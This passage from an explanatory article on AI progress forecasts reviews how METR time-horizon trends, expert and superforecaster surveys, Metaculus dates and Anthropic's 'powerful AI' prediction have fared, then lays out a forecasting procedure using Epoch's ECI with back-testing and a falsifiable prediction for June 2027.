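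Developers can also speed up for reasons that won't last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the recent pace partly to reinforcement learning taking a growing share of compute, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large. The prediction is sensible because a share can't keep growing tenfold. But like the S-curve, it is hard to check because the tasks are saturated.

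### The record of recent forecasts

Forecasts have missed in both directions, sometimes over the same period. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, implied growth of about 2.4× over nine months. METR (2026), a January note by one of the main researchers behind that trend, reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the first paper. It also warned that many people overstate the precision of METR's measurements. Meanwhile, Redwood Research judged in late 2025 that AI was somewhat behind the predictions of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that describes a rapid path to superintelligence.

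A forecast from 2026 fell behind even faster. Using data up to April, researchers predicted that the length of problem a model can solve without writing out intermediate steps could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model nearly saturated these tasks too, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7-minute forecast for 2028.

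*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) finds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert also substantially underestimates progress. The paper's long-range forecasts can't be graded yet. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, by 2050 if it arrives this century. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 2047.

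In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus listed much earlier dates, but for differently defined events: August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. A forecast date can move later even when the forecaster's view hasn't changed, though people often treat this as a failed forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening each year. The median date is then about three years away. If a year passes without the event, the median is still about three years away, so the date has moved a year later. A fairer test would score the probabilities forecasters gave for events happening by a set deadline.

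In its best-known prediction, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research proposed counting the prediction as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do virtually all AI research and development, or most other research and office work that people can do remotely, without human help. It gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

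To allow an earlier check, Redwood Research also worked out which milestones would have to be met along the way. It did this by compressing the timeline from *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. Anthropic never endorsed these milestones.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8× | A day's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Two weeks' work |
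| September 2026 | About 5× | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |

AI appears to be behind this schedule, since people still led most of Anthropic's research and development in August. Full automation of research engineering by December looks unlikely. However, the trend Redwood Research used to argue against the prediction was too slow. It implied a 16-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level by May.

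If Anthropic meant roughly a 50% chance, a single miss wouldn't show that its judgement was poor. But Dario Amodei made a related forecast, that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, and Redwood Research concluded that this hadn't happened. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, so even at his own company Amodei's forecast seems to have been at least eight months early.

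### A forecasting procedure

Forecasters can reduce these errors by choosing a measure that still has room to rise, comparing several windows and testing the method on data they didn't use to build it. The ECI is currently better than the time horizon for this purpose because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to it. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 points on the ECI in June 2026. The table extends three past rates by one year.

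| Start of window | Points a year | Forecast for June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 11.2 | 174 |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 14.2 | 177 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.9 | 177 |

The three forecasts lie close together, which makes the result look more certain than it is. One way to test the method is to hide the recent data and predict them from earlier data. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the frontier rose 14.8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5 to June 2026 gives 162.4 points, within 0.1 points of Claude Fable 5's score. But the same method did worse when the line through non-reasoning models was extended from September 2024 to August 2025. It gave about 138, 12 points below GPT-5's score of 150.

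More complicated curves also need to pass this test. METR compared curves by how well they predicted groups of tasks left out of the fit. The best one used the same steepness for every model, because estimating a separate steepness for each mostly fitted noise.

The interval should reflect past forecasting errors, including the large ones. Allowing for a 12-point miss in either direction gives a range from 165 to 189 for June 2027. Two test cases are too few to attach a probability to this range, but it reflects the uncertainty better than the three-point spread between the windows does. A pace 1.4 times as fast would lead to about 182 points, which is still well inside the range.

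Finally, the forecaster should write down what result would prove the forecast wrong, and specify which version of the index will be used so that a later revision can't change the outcome. Someone who expects a speed-up could predict that by the end of June 2027 at least three released models, from two or more developers, will score above 182. If that doesn't happen, the forecast was wrong, even if progress speeds up later.
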